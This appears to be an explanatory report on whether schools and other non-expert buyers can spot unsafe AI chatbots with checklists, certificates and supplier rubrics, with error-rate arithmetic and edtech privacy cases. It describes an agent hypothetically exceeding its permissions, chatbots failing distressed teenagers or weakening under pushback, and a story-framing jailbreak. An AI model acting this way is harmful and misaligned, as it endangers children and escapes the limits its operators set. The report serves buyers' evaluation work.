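# Can Non-Expert Buyers Detect Unsafe AI Behavior with Checklists?

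## What buyers are asked to judge and what they can see

Schools, councils, public agencies and small firms buy AI systems, often with nobody on staff who can evaluate them. Instead, they tend to have documents such as a checklist from a ministry or consortium, a form filled in by the supplier, or a certificate. Studies can test whether these documents let buyers identify products that will behave badly in use, but most of the relevant measurements come from a neighboring field, the privacy and security of educational software.

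Take a school district that wants a tutoring chatbot for its middle schools, a program that answers students' typed questions in free text. Before a tool enters a classroom, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Schools Spend Billions on AI*, the supplier usually signs an agreement on how it will process data and fills in a questionnaire about security, and the district reviews the legal, privacy and security side. By the end, the district's staff have seen roughly the following:

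- a demonstration, which the supplier runs. USC Rossier, the education school of the University of Southern California, suggests asking at this point how much pilot testing came before launch;
- the supplier's policies on privacy and safety;
- a completed questionnaire;
- one or more certificates, often for information security;
- a contract, usually with a data privacy agreement, which lists the student data that the supplier may collect.

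Buyers do not see the model's internals, other customers' conversations with the chatbot, or the full results of the supplier's own tests. Suppliers lack some of this information too. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the GovAI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments wrote for AI suppliers. Many suppliers build on another company's model and could not answer questions about its training data. Of 39 completed forms, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a performance measure but gave no number for it. Suppliers were much better at describing what their tools were for.

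A contract can get more out of a supplier than a voluntary form can. In September 2026 Microsoft signed the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), an agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training body led by the American Federation of Teachers. Microsoft must publish the known limitations and failure modes of its school AI products, hold or pursue a list of certificates, log access to student data and give notice of changes. Fortune (2026) reported that districts that adopt the terms can cancel and seek damages if a supplier breaks them. But access logs show who opened the data, not whether the chatbot's replies were safe. The Academy also intends to have its own users' conversations deleted at the end of each session unless it chooses to keep them longer. This is good for privacy, but it removes the record anyone would need to work out later how the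 chatbot had treated a frightened child. According to Sequeira, Allentown, Pennsylvania, insists that chat logs remain the district's property. Such logs exist only once students have used the product.

### Terms

A non-expert buyer is a person or organization that chooses and pays for an AI system without staff trained to evaluate one. Such a buyer can be large or small. The Los Angeles school district paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, which later filed for bankruptcy and whose founder faced fraud charges. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) states more generally that many districts lack the capacity to evaluate suppliers' claims or negotiate protective contracts.

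Unsafe behavior is what a system does in use that harms or endangers people, whatever the supplier promises in its documents. Document evidence consists of policies, contracts, attestations and test reports. Behavioral evidence is a record of what the system did when someone used or measured it. A supplier's test report is hard to classify because it is a document that describes behavior. The buyer has to take on trust which questions the supplier asked, which it left out and how it graded the replies.

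The Academy's agreement includes a 25-step checklist for its privacy officer. The officer must "test" the tools for deleting data, reading logs and exporting records, "review" the controls and crisis protocols for self-harm, violence and sexual content, and "confirm" that users cannot reach features that simulate friendship. The officer could confirm this by testing the chatbot directly, but reading the supplier's statement would also satisfy the wording.

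In a buyer self-assessment, the buyer judges the product, usually from the supplier's documents. In a supplier self-assessment, the supplier judges its own product and publishes or submits the result, often through a vendor questionnaire, which is a standard form about the supplier's controls and practices. The two overlap in practice, because a district officer who reads and scores a completed questionnaire is carrying out a buyer self-assessment using only facts the supplier provided.

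Some buyers score products against a central rubric, a set of criteria that a ministry, agency or consortium writes for many buyers to use. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) found such rubrics in the guidance of Montana, Michigan and North Carolina, while many states offered no practical advice on evaluating suppliers.

Two error rates describe how well any of these methods works. The miss rate is the share of unsafe products that an assessment passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe products that it flags. An assessment that approves everything has no false alarms but a miss rate of 100%. Nobody can calculate either rate from documents alone, because that requires some independent knowledge of which products are unsafe.

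### Three routes to a decision

A buyer can apply a checklist, rely on a certificate, or test the system. Most real purchases mix them.

A checklist is a fixed list of questions or requirements used to decide whether to buy, reject or investigate a product. The Southern Regional Education Board, a consortium of 16 US states, publishes one for schools called *AI Procurement Questions*. It includes questions about how the product complies with privacy and security requirements, whether the district has run a pilot, and whether the district reviews its AI tools every year. The questions are sensible, but several concern the district's own conduct. A well-run district could answer them all well and still buy a chatbot that mishandles a suicidal student. England's *Generative AI* (2025) product safety standards, which address suppliers first and schools second, are closer to a product specification.

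In third-party certification, an organization that is neither the buyer nor the supplier assesses the product or the company and issues a certificate. This appeals to non-experts because someone else has done the judging. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies use SOC 2 and ISO certificates as a rough guide to whether a supplier is well run, but that no comparable certification system exists for model behavior, bias or fitness for a particular setting. The nearest item on the Academy's list is ISO 42001, a standard for how an organization manages AI. Microsoft has not completed that assessment for its school products and is aiming for the end of 2027.

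Only testing lets the buyer see the system act. A behavioral test is a planned set of interactions whose outputs someone grades against stated criteria. Few district trials are that formal. Sumner County, Tennessee, wanted to raise stalled middle school reading scores. It tried an AI literacy tool called Coursemojo for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, and kept it. This was a good way to learn whether teachers found the tool useful, but a trial like it would reveal little about whether a chatbot is safe. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 1,000, and 25 students each have one conversation a day for five days. The chance that none of the 125 conversations includes a dangerous reply is 0.999^125, or about 88%. If 10,000 students each had one conversation a day with the same chatbot, the district should expect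 ten dangerous replies a day.

### Unsafe behavior a buyer would care about

For a school, the gravest example is a harmful reply to a child in distress. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, based on 106 scenarios written by clinicians. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria that applied, and 24.9% when they were told that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. This instruction made little difference in some of the worst cases. The failure rate on responding to the risk stayed at 52% when a simulated teenager hinted at suicide, and close to 75% for self-harm. Another model graded the replies, and the study accessed the chatbots through their developer interfaces, without the filters that a school supplier might add. These rates therefore do not transfer to any particular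 tutoring product, but they make it unwise to assume that the underlying model will respond safely on its own.

A layperson reading the transcripts might not spot the failures, either. In several case studies in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), the harmful replies were warm in tone, so a buyer would not catch them by checking whether the chatbot sounds kind.

Biased recommendations are harder to see because spotting them usually requires comparing how the system treats different students. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told Sequeira about a middle school teacher who was piloting an AI tool and reported that it was misreading English learners or penalizing them unfairly. The students had noticed it themselves. The anecdote is secondhand, but it fairly illustrates how such a fault comes to light when nobody has planned a comparison. The nonprofit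 Common Sense Media assessed several AI assistants for teachers, including Google's and Khan Academy's, for effectiveness, safety and bias. It rated the category "Moderate Risk" and warned that such tools can shape what students learn without students or teachers realizing it.

Chatbots can also give false advice with confidence. Education Week (2026) reported that when a test user mentioned hearing voices, the chatbot Grok replied that the CIA was running psychological operations on the user's skull. Most false answers are less strange, so they are more likely to go unnoticed. Under the Academy's agreement, an inaccurate answer is not in itself a breach if the supplier keeps reasonable safeguards and acts once it learns of a significant problem. Given how these models work, a supplier probably could not promise more, but this means a buyer cannot judge accuracy from the contract.

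The last example is an agent that exceeds its permissions. An agent is an AI system that not only produces text but also takes actions, such as sending messages, submitting work or changing settings. A tutoring agent that is only allowed to read a student's assignments might submit one. The Academy's agreement forbids systems from acting beyond their authorized limits and requires student features with outside consequences to stay off until an administrator enables them. An administrator can see whether a feature is on, but can't tell from the setting whether the agent will stay within its limits once enabled.

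### How AI behavior differs from data handling and security controls

A technician can check whether a reading app sends students' names to an advertising company by running a network traffic test, which records what data the app sends, and to whom, while someone uses it. If the same version of the app does the same thing under the same settings, a second recording will usually match the first. Tests of encryption and access controls are similarly repeatable, but a chatbot's replies are less stable.

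**Outputs vary between runs.** Language models normally choose each word partly by chance, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a compliant answer the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the amount of chance. Depending on the model, the verdict for 18% to 28% of the requests changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full compliance. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text accounted for much of the instability, while the 15 requests about self-harm were the most stable group. That is somewhat reassuring for schools, but 15 requests is a small sample.

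Larsen's models are much smaller than those behind the leading products. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on puzzles that most people find easy. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get four close variants of a puzzle right, four times each. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got wrong only some of the time. The puzzles involved tasks like counting mugs and were chosen because earlier models had got them wrong, so the results don't estimate how often models fail on safety. But a buyer who tests a model's safety by asking a question once likewise sees only one of the answers it might give.

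**A chatbot's outputs depend on the conversation.** Mock and colleagues ran a conversation with a simulated teenager up to a chosen point, copied it, and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. When the teenager pushed back against a limit that the chatbot had set, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and this held for more than 80% of the chatbots. When the teenager turned down outside help, more than 90% of the chatbots did worse at discouraging emotional dependence. A demonstration in which a salesperson plays a polite student therefore doesn't show buyers how the chatbot would respond to a student who resists limits or refuses help.

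Suppliers also place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the student's first message. In the same study, the instruction about the user's age cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. So a district that tries out a public chatbot learns little about a tutoring product built on the same model with different instructions.

**Outputs change when the supplier updates the model.** After Common Sense Media published a critical test of chatbots and teenagers' mental health, a Meta spokesperson replied that the testing predated important safety updates, Education Week (2025) reported. That may well have been true, but a school could check only by running the test again. This problem is routine because models are replaced so quickly. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting their questions in late July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models they evaluated for their November paper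 came out after that. One model they had used while writing the questions was gone by the time of the evaluation, and requests for it went to its successor. Release notes can usually list what changed in ordinary software, but a new model can answer differently on any subject while the interface stays the same. The Academy's agreement gives a district notice of material changes to how the AI operates, but the district would still need to test again to see their effect.

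This limits what evidence from privacy and security can show. Researchers in those fields can test whether suppliers do what their documents say, and whether readers notice when they do not. *We'll Fix It Later* (2026), a study of privacy in educational technology companies, cites audits which found that public privacy commitments can be incomplete or hard for schools to evaluate. But this evidence does not measure how often a review would miss harmful replies or biased advice. If a document review fails to catch an app that sends data where its policy forbids, a fault that a technician can record and repeat, there is little reason to expect it to catch a chatbot that misbehaves one time in 50. Catching the app, however, would not show that the review would also catch the chatbot. AI is easier for buyers to check in one respect, because anyone can type a question to a chatbot and read the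 reply, while few school administrators can read network traffic.

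## How a checklist turns answers into a verdict

Whoever fills in a checklist has to make several judgments, even though the completed checklist looks like a record of facts. These judgments are easiest to see if we follow one item from start to finish.

### One item, from wording to decision

Products should "offer robust protection against 'jailbreaking'", according to England's product safety standards, *Generative AI*, which the Department for Education updated on 19 January 2026. Jailbreaking means phrasing a request so that a model produces material it would normally refuse. For example, a pupil who asks how to make a weapon and gets no answer might then ask for a story in which a character explains it.

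The first problem is that the standards use the word "robust" without giving a threshold, a list of jailbreaks to try or guidance on who should try them. If a product resists 99 jailbreaks out of 100, one reader could fairly call it robust, while another could object that a school has several hundred pupils who could keep trying until one succeeds.

The supplier then answers. Teachmate, an AI platform for teachers that says it has more than 380,000 users, published a self-declaration against the standards after the update. It says deliberate jailbreaking attempts are unlikely because only teachers use the platform, and that it has "a range of technical measures" against them anyway. Both statements may well be true, but the first is about the users rather than the protection, and the second leaves out what the measures are, how often anyone has tried to get past them and how often they succeeded.

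A trusting reader at the school will notice that Teachmate's chief executive and chief technology officer worked with the Department on the standards, and that the same answer mentions a Cyber Essentials certificate. Cyber Essentials is a UK scheme for basic IT security and does not test a model's replies, but a non-expert could easily take the certificate as support for the claim about jailbreaking. A more skeptical reader will see that the answer includes no evidence.

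The standards have no scoring system, so the school must invent or borrow one. On a scale of 0 to 2, the trusting reader might give the answer a 2 because it addresses the item, and the skeptic might give it a 1 or a 0. All of these scores are defensible, and nobody who sees only the number in a spreadsheet can tell which reasoning produced it.

The school's last step is to decide whether to buy. Teachmate's declaration covers 11 areas worth up to 2 points each, so the maximum score is 22. If the school buys anything that scores at least 18, a product with a zero for security could still pass with 20 points by scoring well in other areas, such as its privacy notice and complaints procedure. The school could make security compulsory instead, but then the purchase may depend on whether one reader gave a vague sentence a 1 or a 2.

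Items that do not apply also make scoring harder. Teachmate answers "not applicable" for five of the 11 areas: filtering, monitoring, cognitive development, emotional and social development, and mental health. This is legitimate because the standards limit those sections to products that learners use. But if the school awards full marks for each, the product gets ten points for safeguards it doesn't need. If the school leaves them out, the score depends entirely on the other six answers. Another supplier, 2Simple, marks the new standards on cognitive development, emotional development and mental health as both "Aligned" and "Not applicable" in its *Purple Mash AI Alignment with DfE Generative AI*. A hurried reader who counts the word "Aligned" would credit the product with three safeguards it doesn't need.

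Schools can get help judging the answers, but some of it comes from suppliers. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* gives schools 13 questions to ask about any AI tool, with an example of a strong and a weak answer to each. It also includes the answers for Skye, the company's AI tutor. The guide fills a gap and may be good, but a school that uses it is judging Skye's competitors by criteria that Skye's supplier wrote.

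### Which standards a document can settle

Some of the English standards are much easier to verify than others. The table sorts a sample of them by the minimum evidence needed to determine whether each one is met.

| Standard | What would verify it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has carried out a data protection impact assessment | Document: read the assessment | Whether its analysis is sound |
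| The supplier publishes a mental health crisis protocol | Document: read the protocol | Whether the product follows it |
| Administrators can set different permission levels | Visible feature: look at the settings | Very little |
| Learners cannot bypass the hard time limit | Visible feature: try it on a demonstration account | How long the limit should be |
| The product alerts supervisors to harmful searches | Visible feature: trigger one alert | What share of harmful searches it must catch |
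| Filtering holds throughout a conversation | Repeated testing: many long conversations | How long, how many and how many failures are acceptable |
| The product has robust protection against jailbreaking | Repeated testing: many attempts by different methods | Which methods, and how many may succeed |
| The product detects signs of distress | Repeated testing: many simulated pupils, some of whom only hint | How many signs it may miss |
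| The product avoids flattery and unjustified confidence | Repeated testing: graded replies on many subjects | Who grades them, and where the line is |

Suppliers' documents also need checking. The EDDS Institute, which audits educational technology, told a UK parliamentary committee about its assessments of ten widely used platforms between September and December 2025. It compared the suppliers' claims with technical evidence and what its auditors saw the systems do. Suppliers typically pointed to policies to show compliance, and in several cases they could not produce basic evidence such as a completed data protection impact assessment. The institute did not name the platforms or say how many had each fault, and it may benefit from its recommendation of more independent auditing, since it does that work itself. Still, its finding suggests that a school should ask to see the impact assessment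 instead of asking whether one exists.

Supervisor alerts belong in two categories. A teacher can confirm that the feature exists by typing an obviously forbidden search into a demonstration account and watching the alert arrive. That test shows little about whether an alert would arrive when a pupil misspells a word or only hints at self-harm, and the chatbots in the study by Mock and colleagues often failed on hints. If a checklist has a single box for "alerts supervisors", a buyer can tick it after the easy test without checking the harder cases.

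None of the behavioral standards in the bottom rows of the table comes with a test method or a pass mark. Products must prevent access to harmful content "effectively and reliably", and suppliers must complete "sufficient testing" with a realistic range of users. Teachmate replies that teachers and specialist user groups test its tools, which go live only after a quality sign-off. This is a reasonable description of a process, but the standards give a school no way to decide whether the testing was sufficient. The vagueness was partly deliberate. The January 2025 version of the Department for Education's *Generative AI product safety expectations* set out outcomes and left suppliers to decide how to achieve them. This makes sense when products differ so much and fixed tests would soon go out of date, but it leaves buyers without criteria for judging suppliers' answers.

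The sections that the Department added in January 2026 are more concrete, and a non-expert can check parts of them. Products should not give a full solution until the learner has made a genuine attempt. They should avoid phrases such as "You can trust me" and, outside short role-plays, sentences that begin with "I think". A teacher with no training can paste in a homework question, and if the product simply solves it, the teacher has found a fault in a minute. A good reply is much weaker evidence, because the next one might be different, and a school would need more tries to catch rarer faults.

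Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomed the additions but suspected that many tools already in schools would not meet them, and thought the real test was whether anyone could put them into practice. The Department seems to have seen the need for more detail, since in September 2026 it was still working out with the University of Oxford what the standards mean for actual products. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invited the public to send in mock-ups of imaginary products that comply, that fail, or that raise "genuine questions" about interpretation. Such examples should help schools interpret the standards more consistently. The Department may eventually do some of that interpretation for them. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reported that it opened a consultation in November on a government-run certification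 scheme. But schools can't work out from an example of a bad reply how often a product is allowed to give one.

### Two rubrics that score what suppliers disclose

Rubrics with points attached remove some of the guesswork about scoring. Two American ones show what they tend to measure.

1EdTech is a membership consortium of education suppliers and institutions. 1EdTech's *Generative AI Data Rubric* (2023) has five items, and each concerns what the supplier's policies state:

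- whether the product uses AI, and for what purpose;
- what choice users have about the use of AI;
- whether the AI is the supplier's own or a third party's;
- where the training data came from;
- how the supplier improves the model, and whether it uses people's prompts to do so.

Each item earns 0, 1 or 2 points. For user choice, for example, a policy that lets users opt in gets 2, one that opts them in automatically but lets them leave gets 1, and one that offers no choice or doesn't mention it gets 0. A total of 10 "meets" the rubric, 3 to 9 means "reservations", and 0 to 3 "does not meet", so a score of exactly 3 falls into two bands. Suppliers can mark an item "N/A", but the rubric doesn't explain how that affects the total.

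Employees of Cengage, PowerSchool, Instructure and Accelerate Learning, all suppliers, wrote the rubric, and suppliers also fill it in. According to the consortium's guide, 1EdTech's *TrustEd Apps Generative AI Data Rubric*, 1EdTech then reviews and publishes the result, but only members can see the detailed answers, while everyone else can see only that a self-assessment took place. The guide also includes a sentence that districts can paste into their calls for bids. It requires bidders "to have completed" the rubric, so a supplier that scored zero on every item would still meet the requirement.

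1EdTech presents the rubric as a first section, on privacy, and plans to add others on topics such as validity and bias. A tutoring chatbot could currently earn all ten points and still give a pupil instructions for self-harm, because none of the five items concerns its replies. A perfect score also doesn't show what data the app actually sends; checking that requires a network traffic test.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, wrote a broader rubric and applied it itself. In *Opening the Book*, Quay-de la Vallee, Badurak and Thakur (2025) scored the public information of more than 100 edtech companies on eight elements: the product's uses and limits, the underlying model, its training, its adaptation to education, testing, data governance, the company's governance structures, and how easy this information is to find and understand. Each element is worth up to two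 points, and companies averaged 4 out of 16.

The averages for individual elements are more useful to a buyer than the total. Route Fifty's *New tool aims to help schools vet AI tech in education* (2025) gives 1.2 out of 2 for uses and limits, 0.7 for accessible information, 0.28 for testing and 0.26 for governance structures. Quay-de la Vallee told the outlet that the higher scores made sense because that information overlaps with marketing. Kuehnert and colleagues found much the same pattern in suppliers' forms for US governments.

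A company that scores 0 for testing may have tested its product and not published the results, or it may not have done much testing at all, according to Quay-de la Vallee. A careful company that doesn't publish its results therefore gets the same score as a careless one. A company can also earn points for publishing test results even if the results are bad. That is acceptable in a transparency rubric, which CDT meant as a guide to what schools should demand before buying. A low score is a good reason to send the supplier questions, but using it to judge whether the product is safe would be close to guessing.

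### Whether two assessors give the same answer

A checklist can be accurate only if its verdict depends more on the product than on the person filling it out. Researchers test this by having several people assess the same products against the same criteria. They often report the level of agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

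The study closest to a busy buyer's situation concerns health apps. In *Interrater Reliability of mHealth App Rating Measures*, Powell, Torous and colleagues (2016) had six reviewers rate 20 apps for depression or quitting smoking on 22 measures. The reviewers were clinicians, technology experts and researchers, but they had no training in the measures and spent only several minutes on each app. Only one measure, how interactive the app was, reached the study's agreement threshold of 0.667.

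Alpha was surprisingly low for some measures. It was only 0.55 for whether an app has an explicit privacy policy, even though that is a yes-or-no question. It was 0.16 for whether the app states an advertising policy and 0.15 for errors and performance problems, the measure nearest to behavior. Powell and colleagues point out that a hurried reviewer can miss a feature that is plainly present. The apps also caused confusion. Several of the smoking apps had a password for their social network but not for the rest of the app, so reviewers had no clear yes-or-no answer on password protection. A school would have the same difficulty rating a chatbot that filters text but not images.

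Tighter criteria should help. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, argue that many existing methods rely on narrative statements that assessors can interpret differently. Their own method tells the assessor which file or log to inspect for each security control and how to score it from 0 to 3. Software then applies fixed rules, so the same scores always produce the same risk levels. But people still assign the scores, and school buyers mostly get narrative documents rather than files and logs.

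Some studies have found better agreement than Powell and colleagues did. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people from academia and industry rated security threats to a payment system for AI agents after practicing on two examples. They filled in 21 narrow factors, which together determined a severity band, and that band matched the original assessor's in 111 of 120 cases. This figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, and broad bands can hide small differences. Still, breaking a vague judgment into narrow ones seems sensible for school checklists too.

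Agreement was also good in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), in which 16 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored how reports on AI models dealt with seven kinds of social impact. Two volunteers scoring the same item matched exactly in 333 of 390 cases, and alpha was 0.75 for reports from a model's release and 0.83 for later ones. This is probably the best evidence that people can read AI documents consistently. But these readers knew the field, and a district officer who has never seen an evaluation report may be less consistent. Training seems to matter in health apps too, since *Examining Predictors of Real-World User Engagement with Self-Guided eHealth Interventions* cites several studies in which trained raters reached sufficient agreement on scales of this kind.

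Raters can agree on a checklist's items but disagree on the verdict. In *German Mobile Apps in Rheumatology*, raters agreed well on individual items and on sections of a standard app rating scale, with coefficients of 0.84 and 0.82, but poorly on each app's overall score, at 0.53. The estimate for the overall score is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.81. Agreement was possibly lower on the overall score because the apps' totals were close together, between 2.81 and 4.19, so small differences between raters could change the order. Similar disagreement is likely when schools rank shortlisted products by total score.

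All this concerns whether scores are consistent, not whether they are correct. Two readers could both give Teachmate's answer on jailbreaking a 2 without either knowing whether the protection works.

### Why a checklist can work in an operating room

People who recommend checklists often have surgery or aviation in mind, and surgical checklists have had some impressive results. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operating teams, with pauses before anesthesia, before the first cut and at the end. After eight hospitals adopted it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%, according to *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children’s Surgery*. *Surgical checklists* describes the evaluations as overwhelmingly positive and cites a study of emergency surgery that found a 62% relative reduction in deaths, though it notes problems with how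 hospitals use the list.

Later evidence is more mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a systematic review of 25 studies, found that the checklist did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery. A fall in deaths after a hospital adopts a checklist can also have other causes, such as better staffing or a general push for safety, so the early figures probably overstate the checklist's own effect.

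When the checklist works, it is fairly clear why. One item prompts the team to give antibiotics on time, which prevents infections. If nobody has given them, someone in the room can do it immediately. According to the review, the pauses also help indirectly by improving communication and the team's general attitude to safety. A buyer who reads "robust protection against jailbreaking" can't make a comparable fix, because ticking the box doesn't change the filter.

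Some evidence suggests that checklists mainly improve the outcomes their items target. *The Creation of a Pediatric Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers* reports improvements in outcomes that the WHO checklist targets, including deaths and wound infections, but none in deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot that the checklist does not target. By analogy, buyers have little reason to expect a privacy rubric to improve a chatbot's replies to a distressed child.

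The comparison holds better for items that a school controls. Under the English standards, a product should collect and confirm the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead before anyone can activate it. The school can enter the right name, send a test alert and make sure somebody reads it. It can also set permission levels and schedule a yearly review. The Southern Regional Education Board's questions about a district's own conduct are weak evidence about a product, but they are probably where a checklist helps most, because the person reading the question can fix the problem.

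### What a pass is worth

Even an inconsistent checklist that relies on documents might catch some bad products. How much it helps depends on both its miss rate and its false alarm rate, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a district is choosing among 100 products, 20 of which are unsafe. Its checklist flags 60% of the unsafe products and 30% of the safe ones, so its miss rate is 40% and its false alarm rate is 30%.

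| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Passed | 8 | 56 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 64 products that pass, 8 are unsafe, or 12.5%. A district that picked a product at random would run a 20% risk, so the checklist usefully cuts the risk by more than a third. Flags are less reliable than passes, because 24 of the 36 flagged products are safe. Investigating every flagged product would therefore take some extra time, but rejecting them all would rule out many safe products.

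Now suppose the checklist flags 30% of both groups. It passes 14 unsafe products and 56 safe ones, so 20% of the products that pass are unsafe, the same share the district started with. A stricter checklist that flags 60% of both groups passes 8 unsafe products and 32 safe ones, which is 20% unsafe again. It looks more rigorous because it rejects more products, but a pass still gives the buyer no information about whether a product is safe.

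In general, if *p* is the share of products that are unsafe, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of passed products that are unsafe is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

When the checklist passes unsafe and safe products equally often, *m* equals 1 − *f* and the expression reduces to *p*. The result also depends heavily on how many products in the market are unsafe. If 50 of the 100 products were unsafe, the first checklist, unchanged, would pass 20 unsafe and 35 safe ones, so more than a third of its passes would be wrong.

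Disagreement between assessors moves a checklist closer to the useless case. Suppose the answers for half the products are so vague that the verdict is effectively a coin toss. The first checklist would then flag 55% of the unsafe products and 40% of the safe ones. Of the 57 products that pass, 9 would be unsafe, or about 16%. More than 40% of the checklist's original benefit would be lost.

A checklist can also do harm. The EDDS Institute reported that systems with strong compliance narratives may lack working safeguards, while technically robust systems may lack good governance structures. If that were common enough, a rubric that rewards well-written policies might flag 30% of unsafe products and 40% of safe ones. It would pass 14 unsafe and 48 safe products. The risk among those that pass would be almost 23%, slightly worse than picking at random, and the district couldn't tell this from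 the completed forms.

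## Edtech privacy pledges and contracts checked against network traffic

Finding real error rates requires noting which products in a large set carry a reassuring document, then measuring what all of the products do. Researchers have done this for the privacy of educational apps, once across the United States and once in Utah. The documents were a public pledge, several certificates and a standard contract. Testers examined the apps' network traffic and looked up which companies owned the receiving addresses.

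Unlike an app-store privacy label, a recording of an app's network traffic doesn't depend on the supplier's own account of the app. But it covers only the data that leaves the device, and it doesn't show how well the supplier guards that data afterwards or what an advertising company does with it.

### How the Student Privacy Pledge worked

In 2014, the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum and the trade body Software & Information Industry Association launched the Student Privacy Pledge, a list of about a dozen commitments that education technology companies could sign. Signatories promised not to sell students' personal information and not to collect or share more of it than schooling required, unless a parent or student agreed. They also promised to run a reasonable security program and to explain clearly what they collected.

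Companies had to apply to sign the Pledge, and the Forum read each applicant's privacy policy and terms of service and asked for changes where these did not match the commitments. By the time 436 companies had signed, nearly every applicant had changed its "privacy practices and/or policies" to get in, according to the Forum's *How the Student Privacy Pledge Bolsters Legal Requirements*. That is a real effect, but a reviewer who reads policies can confirm only changes to the policies, not changes to companies' practices. Keith, Giboney and colleagues (2025), in *Utah EdTech App Data Collection and Sharing*, thought the Pledge amounted to "little more than a third-party verification of a privacy policy".

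The Forum's better argument was that a company that signed the Pledge and then broke it could face legal action for deception. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive the public. The Forum also preferred to bring a signatory that broke the Pledge back into compliance rather than expel it, because an expelled company would no longer be bound by it.

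Critics doubted that anyone would use these powers. In 2021 Ferrari, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that none of the 66 consumer privacy cases the FTC had reviewed since the start of 2018 focused mainly on student privacy. The Forum seemed to have no routine for checking whether signatories kept their promises. The Pledge also exempted "de-identified" information without defining it, so a company might replace a student's name with an ID number and argue that the Pledge didn't cover the rest of a detailed profile.

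For a buyer, the worst of these gaps was the Pledge's limited scope. A company could sign if it had just one product designed and marketed for schools, and the commitments applied only to its school products. A teacher who saw the company's name on the list could easily assume the commitments covered everything it made. The Forum called this one of the most common misunderstandings about the Pledge.

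The Forum reported that many districts consulted the list when they reviewed suppliers. Few seem to have relied on it alone. In Utah, Keith and colleagues found a handful of apps, including Bloomz and Mathigon, whose only approval appeared to be the Pledge.

### Two signatories that had breaches

Illuminate Education sold software for tracking attendance, grades and student progress. An intruder had access to its student data between December 28, 2021 and January 8, 2022. After news of the breach broke, the Future of Privacy Forum opened a review and asked the company whether it had encrypted all student information. Illuminate would not confirm that it had. The Forum removed the company from its Student Privacy Pledge and referred the case to the FTC and the attorneys general of California and New York, as it explained in *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge*.

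Enforcement came slowly. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025) reports that Connecticut, California and New York secured $5.1 million from Illuminate on November 6, 2025. According to Regulatory Oversight's *Key Takeaways from California, Connecticut, and New York's $5.1M Settlement* (2025), the states accused the company, among other things, of misrepresenting that it complied with the Pledge after the Forum had dropped it. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement* notes that the claim appeared in Illuminate's privacy policy, so a school that checked the policy instead of the list would have wrongly concluded that the company still complied with the Pledge.

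The federal case revealed security failures that the paperwork had left out. The FTC alleged that the intruder used the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier, and reached the data of 10.1 million students. A contractor had warned Illuminate of many weaknesses as early as January 2020. The company's contracts with school systems promised encryption, but it stored student data in plain text until at least January 2022. The FTC proposed an order on December 1, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *FTC Orders Ed Tech Firm to Secure Data After Student Data Breach*, 2025) and finalized it on June 5, 2026 (EPIC, *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education*, 2026). The final order requires a security program and limits what data the company may collect and keep.

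The Forum was right that regulators could use a broken promise, but the final federal order came more than four years after the breach, so Ferrari was also right that a school could not count on the promise. A network traffic test would not have helped either, because the old employee login and the unencrypted database were on the supplier's systems, which a tester with a tablet can't inspect.

PowerSchool's mobile app was among those schools recommended most, and in 2022 it carried the Student Privacy Pledge, a children's privacy certificate, a 1EdTech certificate and a standard data privacy agreement. Someone later stole personal information about students and teachers from another PowerSchool product, its student records system. Public reports indicated that the breached account lacked multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. PowerSchool did not answer the Future of Privacy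 Forum's questions within the usual 30 days, and the Forum removed it from the Pledge, according to *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge*. This does not prove that the mobile app misbehaved, but it shows that a school can learn little about one product from four badges on another product from the same company.

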